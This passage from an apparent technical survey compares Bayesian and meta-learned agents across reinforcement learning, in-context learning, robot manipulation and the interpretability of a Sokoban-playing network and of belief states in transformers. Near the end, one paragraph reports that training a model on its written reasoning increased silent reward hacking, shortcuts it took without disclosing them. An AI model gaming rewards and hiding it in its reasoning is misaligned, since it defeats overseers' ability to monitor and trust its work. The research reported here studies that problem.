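### VariBAD and explicit beliefs

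Designers can also make the network represent its belief separately. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) splits the agent into three parts. A recurrent encoder turns the history of states, actions and rewards into a belief, which is the mean and spread of a Gaussian over a short list of numbers describing the current task. A decoder learns to predict the episode's past and future states and rewards from those numbers, so they have to capture how the task works. The policy receives the current state and the belief, so it can act differently when it is unsure.

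The first test of VariBAD used a 5 by 5 grid with a hidden goal. An agent that explores Bayes-optimally searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. Posterior sampling needed six episodes because it headed for one sampled goal at a time and often crossed cells it had already ruled out.

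The decoder also makes VariBAD easier to interpret. Zintgraf and colleagues used it to plot how likely the agent considered each cell to contain the goal, and the probabilities fell to zero as the agent ruled cells out. The weights remain unreadable, but a person can see what the agent currently believes about the goal. The designers added the decoder for training, and the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

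VariBAD without its decoder and the associated training objective is essentially RL², an earlier meta-learning method that keeps everything in one recurrent memory, so comparing the two is close to testing what an explicit belief adds. On four simulated walking and running tasks, both adapted within their first episode and came close to a policy that was told the task. RL² did worse on one task and learned more slowly and less stably. The explicit belief helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from representing uncertainty and how much from the decoder's additional training signal.

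Other results for RL² are much worse. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL² matched the Bayes-optimal solution on simple bandits but performed very poorly on several locomotion benchmarks and on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. On MetaWorld, it improved slightly at first and then hardly learned anything more. An optimum that is Bayesian in theory is of little use if training never gets near it. Two of the four tests in the VariBAD paper only required the agent to work out whether to run forwards or backwards, which may explain why RL² did so well there.

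### AdA and training at scale

DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), applies the method with far more computation. The agent sees a three-dimensional world through first-person images. Many of its tasks have hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch, so it has to experiment. It gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at the same task and keeps its memory between them.

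DeepMind trained AdA for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. AdA improved with additional trials on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. On 30 new tasks that DeepMind's researchers designed by hand, its median score rose about as quickly as that of human players. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag.

AdA's failures fit the theory. For example, it failed a task that people could solve, in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. Tool use of this kind is extremely rare in the training tasks, and a Bayesian agent whose prior gave it almost no probability would also need a lot of evidence before trying it. The breadth of the training tasks also mattered, since networks of the same size scored higher when they trained on the full pool than on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks.

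These results show that AdA adapts quickly, but they can't show that it is Bayes-optimal, because nobody can compute the optimal policy for such complex tasks. Its training also departed from the simple theory, which assumes a fixed distribution of tasks. An automatic curriculum kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. This greatly improved the results, but it also means that AdA's implied prior, if it has one, isn't simply the pool of tasks.

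At 30 frames a second, 100 billion training steps amount to more than a century of play, even if each step is only one frame. AdA learns a new task in minutes, but a fair comparison has to count all its data, and by that measure it is one of the least data-efficient agents discussed here.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses two remaining weaknesses of such agents: they overfit the goals they trained on and rarely keep adapting beyond the episode length used in training. The extra ten steps that Mikulik and colleagues' networks managed may therefore be poor evidence of what happens on harder tasks. Researchers are now applying the same approach to language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others, such as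 Mastermind, that need different strategies.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A language model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The model's training resembles the grasping example, because it learns to predict the next word in a vast range of documents by minimising log loss. Researchers therefore ask whether in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference.

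The evidence is strong for transformers trained on artificial data with a known prior. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time and another on coins with every possible bias. They then tested both on the first kind of coin, to measure how much the more specific prior was worth. They also trained transformers on sequences of symbols, in which each symbol depends on the one before, and compared them with exact Bayesian predictors:

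| Test | Exact Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Bits saved by the two-coin prior over 256 tosses | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Bits saved per symbol by using the order of the symbols | 0.262 | 0.263 |
| Extra bits per symbol when the assumed structure is wrong | 2.299 | 2.309 |

The last row is a case of misspecification. In training, each symbol stood for a pair of values that changed independently. In the test, Feder and Urbanke shuffled the symbols' labels so that the values no longer changed independently. Both predictors kept relying on the old structure, and in theory the loss remains however long the sequence is. The transformer had learned the Bayesian agent's weakness as well as its strengths, which counts against any general claim that acting like a Bayesian agent improves generalisation.

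Larger transformers predicted better when the structure was hard to find. In one test, the grouping of labels changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers were about 0.14 bits per symbol worse than a predictor that knew the source, and no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training reduced the gap to 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the exact Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke used networks of at most 26 million parameters, and caution that equal loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior.

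Other studies of artificial tasks found similar results. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on a mixture of task families reproduced the behaviour of the exact Bayesian mixture. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues in which transformers often matched or came close to computationally intensive methods such as HMC, and often stayed close when the test data differed from the training data.

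The evidence is weaker for language models trained on ordinary text. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so earlier work could not distinguish Bayesian inference from learned rules of thumb. Researchers can still test for consistency. A Bayesian agent's predictions have the martingale property, which means that it can't expect its own belief to move in a particular direction. After three successful grasps, the agent with a uniform prior puts the chance of another success at 0.8. One more grasp will change this to 5/6 if it succeeds or 4/6 if it fails, and the average of the two is

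0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8

GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B failed this test in experiments by Falck and colleagues, which are described in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025). The models' predictions consistently drifted, especially on longer sequences. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. The tested models are now old, so current ones may drift by a different amount. *From Drift to Coherence* also proposes a way to make a model's predictions stable and consistent.

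The two sets of results are compatible. The log-loss argument requires many fresh tasks from a stable distribution, which researchers can guarantee for simulated coins but not for text from the internet. Feder and Urbanke expect the match to fail without that condition, because the network then has no well-defined Bayesian predictor to imitate.

### Prior-fitted networks for tables of data

Prior-data fitted networks apply this theory in practice. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) describes them as transformers trained on synthetic datasets to map a set of examples and a new input directly to the posterior predictive distribution. The program that the designers write to generate these datasets defines the prior.

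The best-known example, TabPFN, works on tables, such as a list of patients with their measurements and diagnoses. It was trained on tables generated by randomly constructed models of cause and effect. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows as context and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report by its developers, describes a version for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. In their tests, this version led TabArena, a standard benchmark, and matched the accuracy of AutoGluon, a combination of many models tuned for four hours.

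Newer versions of TabPFN still don't outperform other methods on every dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but these differences are within the variation between runs. XGBoost was clearly better on two intensive-care datasets (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759). However, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), which uses versions 3 and 3.5, reports that TabPFN makes predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

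Prior-fitted networks also come closer to passing the consistency test than language models do. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) fed such networks their own predictions as if they were new data. The networks became slightly too confident over the first few steps, which violates the martingale property, but their uncertainty then stabilised.

### Finding and changing the implied prior

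A designer can read a Beta(2, 8) prior directly and change it by editing its two numbers. A meta-trained network stores its prior somewhere in its weights, where a designer can't read it directly. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the prior indirectly. They let the network generate a long sequence from an empty prompt, treating each of its predictions as data, and record the proportion of successes. Repeating this many times gives a sample of success rates from the network's prior. Starting from real observations instead gives a sample from its posterior.

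For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, this procedure recovered a nearly uniform prior. After a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, it recovered a distribution close to the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28). For a network trained on eight linear regression tasks and given an unfamiliar prompt, the recovered distribution matched neither of the two posteriors that Aswadi and colleagues considered. They don't know whether the network was wrong or their method failed, or whether the method would work on large language models.

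The number of training tasks also affects which prior a network learns. A network trained on only a few tasks behaves as if no others were possible. With many training tasks, it behaves as if any similar task were possible, a change that Raventós and colleagues had found earlier. This second behaviour departs from exact Bayesian inference, because the posterior for the training distribution would still consider only the training tasks. The departure helps the network generalise to new tasks.

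Even when a designer can recover the implied prior, changing it means changing the training tasks and retraining the network. The designer has no simple way to add a single new fact to the weights, such as that a particular mug's handle breaks easily. VariBAD's visible belief does not solve this problem. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on tasks outside the training distribution, its inference would be wrong and its policy would not respond properly to the resulting belief.

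Meta-learning does not make an agent safe either. Ortega and colleagues note that training for the best average result ignores how much results vary, so an agent may accept a small risk of disaster. An exact Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may accept the same risk. Ortega and colleagues suggest making agents more cautious by changing the mix of training tasks according to how well the agent does on them.

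Meta-learning can arise by accident. An agent with limited memory that learns from one long stream of data will keep returning to the same memory state, which in effect divides the stream into separate tasks. The agent may then learn a learning method that its designers did not choose and cannot easily control.

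## Robot manipulation with and without pre-training

A network that adapts through its memory gets its prior from its training tasks. Many robots now get much of their knowledge in a similar way, from large networks pre-trained on text, images and recorded robot movements. In 2025 VERSES, the company behind AXIOM, tried to avoid such training by writing in most of a household robot's knowledge by hand. Both approaches are meant to help robots handle objects and rooms they have never encountered.

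### Active inference on the Habitat benchmark

The Habitat rearrangement benchmark simulates a wheeled robot with a seven-joint arm in furnished apartments. In TidyHouse, the robot moves five objects to new places. In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts one in. In SetTable, it fetches a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge. The benchmark supplies the coordinates of each object and its destination, and simplifies grasping by snapping the nearest object within 15 centimetres to the gripper. The tasks therefore test planning, navigation and reaching more than fine handling.

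Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, describe a controller for this robot that needs no offline training. It has four parts, arranged so that an action at one level becomes a goal for the level below:

1. The top level holds beliefs about where the robot and the object are, and picks the next skill, such as moving or picking something up.
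2. A navigation model finds a route across a floor map with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm.
3. A pick-and-place model tries a different direction of approach when a grasp fails.
4. A whole-body controller turns each goal into movements of the wheels and arm.

The whole-body controller compares its belief μ about the robot's current pose with the desired pose μ* and asks for a movement of

f = κ(μ* − μ)

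where κ sets the strength of the pull. If κ is 0.5 per second and the gripper is 40 centimetres from a cup, the formula asks for a speed of 20 centimetres per second, and less as the gripper gets closer. Nearby obstacles add a push away from them. When the arm can't reach its target, the remaining error makes the base drive closer. Roboticists have long steered arms with attracting and repelling forces like these without describing them as inference.

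The map of obstacles is more clearly Bayesian. Like AXIOM's slot mixture, the map is a mixture of Gaussians over position and colour, and the robot updates it with data from its depth cameras by variational inference. But the skills are fixed sequences of goals that Pezzato and colleagues wrote by hand. To open the fridge, for example, the robot grasps the handle, pulls the door along a circular path, lets go and pushes the door from behind. They tuned each skill over a few episodes, and gave the robot the floor map and the state of the doors and drawers.

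The baseline comes from Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*. It learns seven skills by reinforcement learning, and a planner with perfect knowledge of the task runs them in a fixed order. The training took 100 million steps per skill, or 700 million in total. Pezzato and colleagues report these success rates:

| Task | Active inference | Learned skills |
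|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 72.5% | 71% |
| PrepareGroceries | 77% | 64% |
| SetTable | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

Active inference was 21 percentage points ahead in SetTable, where the robot had hand-written routines for the drawer and fridge and knew whether they were open. It was only 1.5 points ahead in TidyHouse, which doesn't require using a drawer or fridge. This suggests that much of the advantage came from knowledge the designers supplied. Retrying failed grasps may also have helped, since the baseline's planner kept to its sequence whatever happened. Pezzato and colleagues report no test of a controller with the same skills and map but no beliefs.

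Their figure for the baseline may also be too low. Gu and colleagues reported an average of 63% for their method on the same three tasks, and using that figure would cut the lead from about 12 points to 3.5. The figures may come from different versions of the method or different test layouts. With 100 episodes per task, a lead of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance.

The result shows that a designer's knowledge can replace hundreds of millions of practice steps in a simulator. But it is poor evidence about how fast a Bayesian agent learns, because this agent learns hardly anything apart from its map.

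### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) gets its knowledge from data. Earlier controllers learned to predict a robot's actions from recordings of its movements. As *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) explains, VLAs extend this approach to many tasks by adding images and written instructions as inputs. Designers typically start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations in which people operate a robot. World-action models are similar but also predict the next camera images. Both are black-box neural policies that have learned a great deal before they are applied to a new task.

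This training doesn't guarantee that they generalise. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GaP*, tested two VLAs on a simulated task from the LIBERO benchmark, in which an arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. Both models had trained on LIBERO's demonstrations. Each result comes from 100 trials:

| Position of the objects | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the demonstrations | 96% | 97% |
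| Shifted within a 20 cm square | 78% | 90% |
| Target item and basket swapped | 15% | 26% |
| Target item swapped with another item | 20% | 10% |

The models handled small shifts fairly well, but not objects that had swapped places. They had apparently learned where to reach as much as which object to look for.

### A general AI model in control of the arm

Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple let a general-purpose AI model control a robot arm without demonstrations (*On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, 2026). They call this an agentic manipulation policy and their system AMP1.

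The AI model writes Python code to look through the cameras, measure objects and specify a series of timed gripper positions. The surrounding software calculates the joint angles, rejects movements that are too fast or out of reach, and carries out the rest. The model then checks the result and revises its plan. The software includes no ready-made skills for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model must write its own in every episode.

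The main simulated test was RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tasks that involve picking up and placing objects. AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of trials, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA on the public leaderboard. Bagherieh and colleagues also compared AMP1 with π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model, on twelve tasks of their own with a real arm:

| System | RoboLab-120 | RoboLab-120, vague instructions | Real trials | Average time per real success |
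|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 104 of 108 | 280 s |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 28.4% | 49 of 108 | 44 s |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 15.2% | 30 of 108 | 62 s |

AMP1 used the AI model Gemini 4 Argon in the simulated tests and Claude Opus 5.5 in the real ones.

The rules for the real trials favoured AMP1 by letting it clear the error and continue when a collision stopped the arm, while the same error ended a trial for the other two. Without this option, AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials, still nearly twice as many as FLUX 3 Action. AMP1 also had depth measurements, which VLAs usually lack, but with Opus 5.5 it scored 75.8% on RoboLab-120 from colour images alone.

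The simulation might have put the VLAs at a disadvantage, because Yang, Dagli and colleagues designed the benchmark in *RoboLab* for policies trained only on real-world data. However, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action had nearly the same success rates on the real arm. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. NVIDIA points out that most published robot benchmarks include too few trials to separate two policies, but AMP1's score comes from 1,200 trials and has a 95% confidence interval of 83.5% to 87.5%.

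AMP1's main weakness is speed. On the real arm, it spent 211 of the 280 seconds waiting for the AI model. The time limit excluded this waiting time, and the simulator paused during it. The model also can't change a movement once it has started, so AMP1 would struggle with an object that slips or rolls away. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are not yet practical.

These models are improving quickly. Earlier in 2026, none of twelve leading models could match the reliability of human-written robot programs in a single attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. In November, AMP1 succeeded in all 700 trials on simulated tasks where programs by human experts had succeeded 82.6% of the time.

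Since AMP1 gets no practice on a task, its score depends on the pre-trained AI model's knowledge and reasoning ability. With the same software, RoboLab-120 scores ranged from 12.8% to 85.6% across 13 models. Adding ready-made routines for grasping and placing raised the scores of the six weakest models by up to 17.6 points. It lowered the scores of the four strongest by up to 7.5 points, because the routines hid failures that these models could otherwise have detected and corrected.

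Some of Bagherieh and colleagues' results suggest that changing the software can matter about as much as changing the model, although they conclude that the choice of model matters far more than any software change. When they replaced the camera images with written descriptions, Opus 5.5's score fell from 82.8% to 36.8%, about what the older Opus 4.5 scored with images. On a subset of 30 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 84.7% in AMP1 but 25.3% in Astranomy, a rival system that limits the model to one small movement at a time and doesn't let it run code.

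AMP1's actions are easier to follow than a VLA's because a person can read the code it runs, although the network that writes the code is still a black box. The results are less reassuring about safety, since most of AMP1's difficulties on the real arm came from collisions with the table, the bin or the robot itself. The software relies on the AI model to check for collisions, and the arm's force limits stop the arm when the model misses one.

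### Programs that AI agents write and rehearse

Chen and colleagues, from Berkeley, NVIDIA and Bosch, use AI agents to write a robot's program but not to run it. Their method, Graph-as-Policy (GaP), is for jobs that a robot repeats many times with some variation, such as packing groceries. The designers supply 3D models of the objects, the range of positions they may appear in, and a library of 51 skills for tasks such as recognising objects and planning movements. The agents connect these skills in a graph that shows how outputs pass from one skill to another.

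The software first checks that the connections are valid. It can then run the graph in a simulator, where the agents analyse the failures and edit the graph. An edit is kept only if it doesn't lower the success rate or slow the robot down on 100 new versions of the task. The finished graph runs on the robot without the agents.

In one task, the robot has to turn on a stove, cook a pan of popcorn and turn the stove off. The first graph succeeded in only 33% of simulated trials because the gripper kept missing the pan. The agents added another grasping method, set the vision system to look for the handle, and adjusted where the robot put the pan down. After ten rounds, the robot succeeded in 94% of simulated trials and 18 of 20 real ones. It also fetched groceries successfully in all 25 real trials and packed 28 of 30 items.

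On the LIBERO task on which the VLAs had done poorly, GaP succeeded in 93% to 97% of trials wherever the objects were, though it was given their exact shapes. An expert's hand-built program loaded crates into a washing machine successfully in 148 of 150 trials, compared with GaP's 143. GaP is also too slow for most factories. After tuning for speed, it could fetch about 124 items an hour in simulation, while Chen and colleagues give the industry standard as 500.

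GaP's program resembles the VERSES controller more than a VLA, because a person can read its skills and the order in which they run. But AI agents did the writing and tuning that Pezzato and colleagues had done by hand. The agents could do this because they could already program and had everyday knowledge, such as that a pan has a handle.

### Data per task and total data

Pre-training acts as a learned prior, so a robot may need only a few observations of a new task. This prior is hidden in the weights, as it is in a meta-trained network.

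This prior also took data to learn. If pre-training uses P units of data, the system then performs K tasks, and each task needs d more, the average data per task is

P/K + d

The Habitat baseline used 700 million steps for three tasks, or about 233 million per task. If the same seven skills served 1,000 tasks, the average would fall to 700,000 steps per task. For AMP1 without practice, d is zero. P is enormous, but so is K, because people use the same AI models for a vast range of other work.

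The systems also differ in what people supplied:

| System | Supplied by designers | Earlier training | Practice on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERSES controller | Skills, floor map, state of doors | None for control | A handful of episodes for tuning |
| Habitat baseline | List and order of skills | 700 million simulated steps | None |
| AMP1 | Robot's geometry, camera tools, checks on movement | General AI model | None |
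| GaP | 51 skills, object models, range of positions | General AI models and vision networks | Rehearsal in simulation when needed |

Even practice data can be easy to undercount. In a separate experiment, Bagherieh and colleagues gave AMP1 a memory for saving notes and code, and tested it on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. After up to 48 practice episodes per task, its success rate rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. But they ran the practice five times for each task and kept the best run, so each result required up to 240 episodes, plus the trials used to choose the run. A single pass through the tasks, with one episode per task, raised the success rate to 57.6%. This is better evidence of learning from little data because it involved no choice between runs.

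Someone who buys a robot for a kitchen or warehouse should care mostly about d, because each practice trial takes time and may break something, while the developer has already paid for P. The buyer also has to consider the time and computation each action takes, which count against AMP1. For a company that trains these models, P is a major cost that pays off only if the model is useful for many tasks.

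Total data matters most to a researcher who wants to know which method learns best. By Chollet's standard, a pre-trained model that succeeds at the first attempt has shown skill but not efficient learning, and the same is true of a controller full of hand-written routines. Total data also matters to someone with an unusual machine that no existing dataset resembles. A pre-trained model may help little there, and the owner would have to collect the missing data. PILCO, which can learn to control a simple machine from a few seconds of movement, would be more useful.

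### The case for active inference in physical robots

Supporters of active inference argue that physical robots need more than a good prior. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) notes that a robot's deadlines, sensor data, power supply and surroundings keep changing. He proposes dividing the robot's probabilistic model into many small units that exchange messages and update only when something changes. The robot could interrupt the calculation at any time and act on its current beliefs. With less power, it would exchange fewer messages and become less accurate but keep working.

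He also argues that a robot needs an explicit posterior to explore well. With only a single number for surprise, the robot can detect that it is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about, so it can't work out which action would be most informative.

AMP1 shows that a robot can seek information without an explicit posterior. When asked to put a yellow block in a bowl with no block visible, it reasoned that the block was probably under a green mug, moved the mug and found the block behind it. In another trial, something blocked the arm, and AMP1 inferred that a shelf was outside the cameras' view. The argument about deadlines is stronger, given how long AMP1 spends thinking. But de Vries presents no benchmark comparisons and says that the engineering case "remains largely unvalidated".

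Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, do offer a comparison. They criticise π0.7, a newer VLA, for needing human guidance in situations outside its training. Their agent follows a learned policy until an observation's surprise exceeds a set threshold, then plans by active inference. They tested it in a simulated driving task with 64 states, which combine four distances, four speeds, the colour of a traffic light and whether a pedestrian is present. In training, pedestrians crossed only when the light was red for cars, but in the test one crossed on green. The agent stopped and waited, and succeeded in every episode, compared with 3% for Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and 5% for a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent.

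The Bayesian agent's failure shows that tracking uncertainty was not enough by itself. The test is also very small, and the world model already had a state for a pedestrian at a green light. Hashash and colleagues acknowledge that a situation outside the model's 64 states would need other methods. A household robot will constantly meet such situations, and AMP1 has been tried in far more varied situations than the Bayesian agent.

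In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) controlled a real robot arm with neural networks that learned a world model and a small set of abstract actions, such as moving a ball from a dish to a pan. The robot chooses among these actions by active inference, which favours actions that advance its goal and actions that could provide information, such as whether a covered pot contains a ball. They report that the robot achieved high success rates and switched between exploring and pursuing its goal. The networks learned from at most 320 human demonstrations, five for each valid pair of eight movement patterns. That is very little data, but all of it came from the same objects and table that the robot then worked with.

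## Reading the plans of a neural Sokoban player

A model-free network can contain plans that people can read, although Zhou and colleagues rate model-free learning "poor" for interpretability and a person can't read much from the weights of a typical policy network. Researchers found such plans in a model-free network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and changed its moves by editing them.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. For every square, each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers, called activations. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each pass is called a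 "tick".

DRC networks solve more puzzles when they get extra computing time before the first move. That looks like planning, but learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC for 250 million steps and examined its activations to find out which it was.

### Finding plans with linear probes

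A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from a network's activations, without changing the network. For each possible answer k, it calculates a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g contains the 32 activations for one square and w_k contains 32 learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. With five possible answers, the probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out much by itself. If it predicts well, the activations probably contain the answer in a simple form.

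Bush and colleagues chose two facts that a planner would need to represent for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible values are up, down, left, right and never. They trained probes to predict these values from the network's activations, and probes trained on the board itself did far worse. The network had therefore computed much of its own future behaviour, which a simple classifier could not do from the board.

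The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, but this would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. A few ticks later, the network had switched to a longer route that worked.

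Bush and colleagues picked these examples from levels they had designed by hand. For a broader test, they made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans matched the player's later moves better over these ticks. The plans often contained errors, mainly about how the player would walk between pushes, but the network usually corrected them later.

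### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding the weights w_k to the network's memory raises the score for answer k by w_k · w_k, so the memory represents that answer more strongly. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of similar size.

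| Edited layer | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on these plans, although the evidence is weaker for boxes in the first layer. Each figure covers 200 levels, but these were 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. The success rates of the random edits also varied greatly, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for the player's route.

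### Reading the network without probes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that these plans can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of another DRC. A channel is one of a layer's 32 activations, viewed across the whole board. They could see planned routes in 59 of the channels. For example, one channel is highly active on squares from which a box will move right. Another 16 represent the next move or the positions of objects, and they could identify no pattern in the remaining 21.

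They then erased the channels' memory of earlier steps. Erasing it in the 59 route channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in only 37 of the route channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the weights build a plan. Activity starts next to boxes and targets and spreads from square to square. A wall produces negative activity, which travels back along the route and erases it. When a box has two possible routes, the more active one suppresses the other.

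Training penalised every step by 0.1, but the network's route channels don't represent a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they are usually the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They also made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Like the edit that let AXIOM ignore colour, these changes show that the researchers understood the network well enough to predict the effect of altering it.

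Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the network's next move, and found that probes were less effective than editing the channels directly. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits made with a probe. For the player's movement, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

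So "poor" is too harsh a rating for this network's interpretability, but the network was unusually easy to study because it is small and its memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they did not establish whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Belief states in transformers

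A Sokoban player sees the whole board, so the network has no hidden state to infer. In tasks that do have hidden states, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers encode Bayesian beliefs about those states in a very simple form. Mikulik and colleagues had already translated a recurrent network's memory into a Bayesian agent's counts.

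One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who knows this rule but joins midway has to infer the source's position. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the next digit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The chance of a 1 is 50% in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the position differ, and so do the forecasts for later digits.

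Shai and colleagues trained small transformers only to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from their activations to the exact Bayesian belief about the source's hidden state. For a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the activations. In another source, many different beliefs give the same next-symbol forecast. There, the distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the transformer's representations of them. Distances between forecasts accounted for only 31%, so the network had kept information it did not need to predict the next symbol.

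Later studies extended this result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks contain the same patterns. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that when a sequence mixes several independent processes, the network stores its belief about each separately. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues found the same separation for simulated agents that respond to one another. Replacing the transformer's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved its predictions about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new belief, though such edits did not work well for every process.

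In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion parameters on long sequences from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly designed. The best probe for each combination of model and process had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and replacing the belief changed the models' predictions accordingly.

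This is good evidence that ordinary language models can track Bayesian beliefs, but the scores overstate how closely they do so. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. For most processes, the main model was only about as accurate as a rule based on the last few symbols. Probes also scored surprisingly well on some sequences with no long-range structure to track.

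Training a belief probe also requires knowing the exact beliefs, which nobody can calculate for ordinary text. A Bayesian agent has an advantage here because its designers know where it stores its beliefs and what they refer to.

Written reasoning is another way to read large models, but training a model on its reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing. In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly) that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

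### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who call Bayesian agents interpretable may mean that the model's variables have names, that the model is small enough to follow, or that a person can predict and correct what the agent does. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others.

AXIOM has named variables, such as position and colour, but it can have up to 5,000 clusters describing situations in a game. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 14 hours. Even then, a reader couldn't tell from a single cluster when it applies, because that depends on how well all the others fit.

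A small model with named variables can also be misleading if its posterior is approximate. Suppose a robot has measured the total mass of its two arm links precisely, at 2 kilograms, but has little data on how the mass is divided between them. In the exact posterior, each link has a mean of 1 kilogram and a standard deviation of 0.3 kilograms, but the total has a standard deviation of only 0.03 kilograms. If one link is heavier than expected, the other must be lighter.

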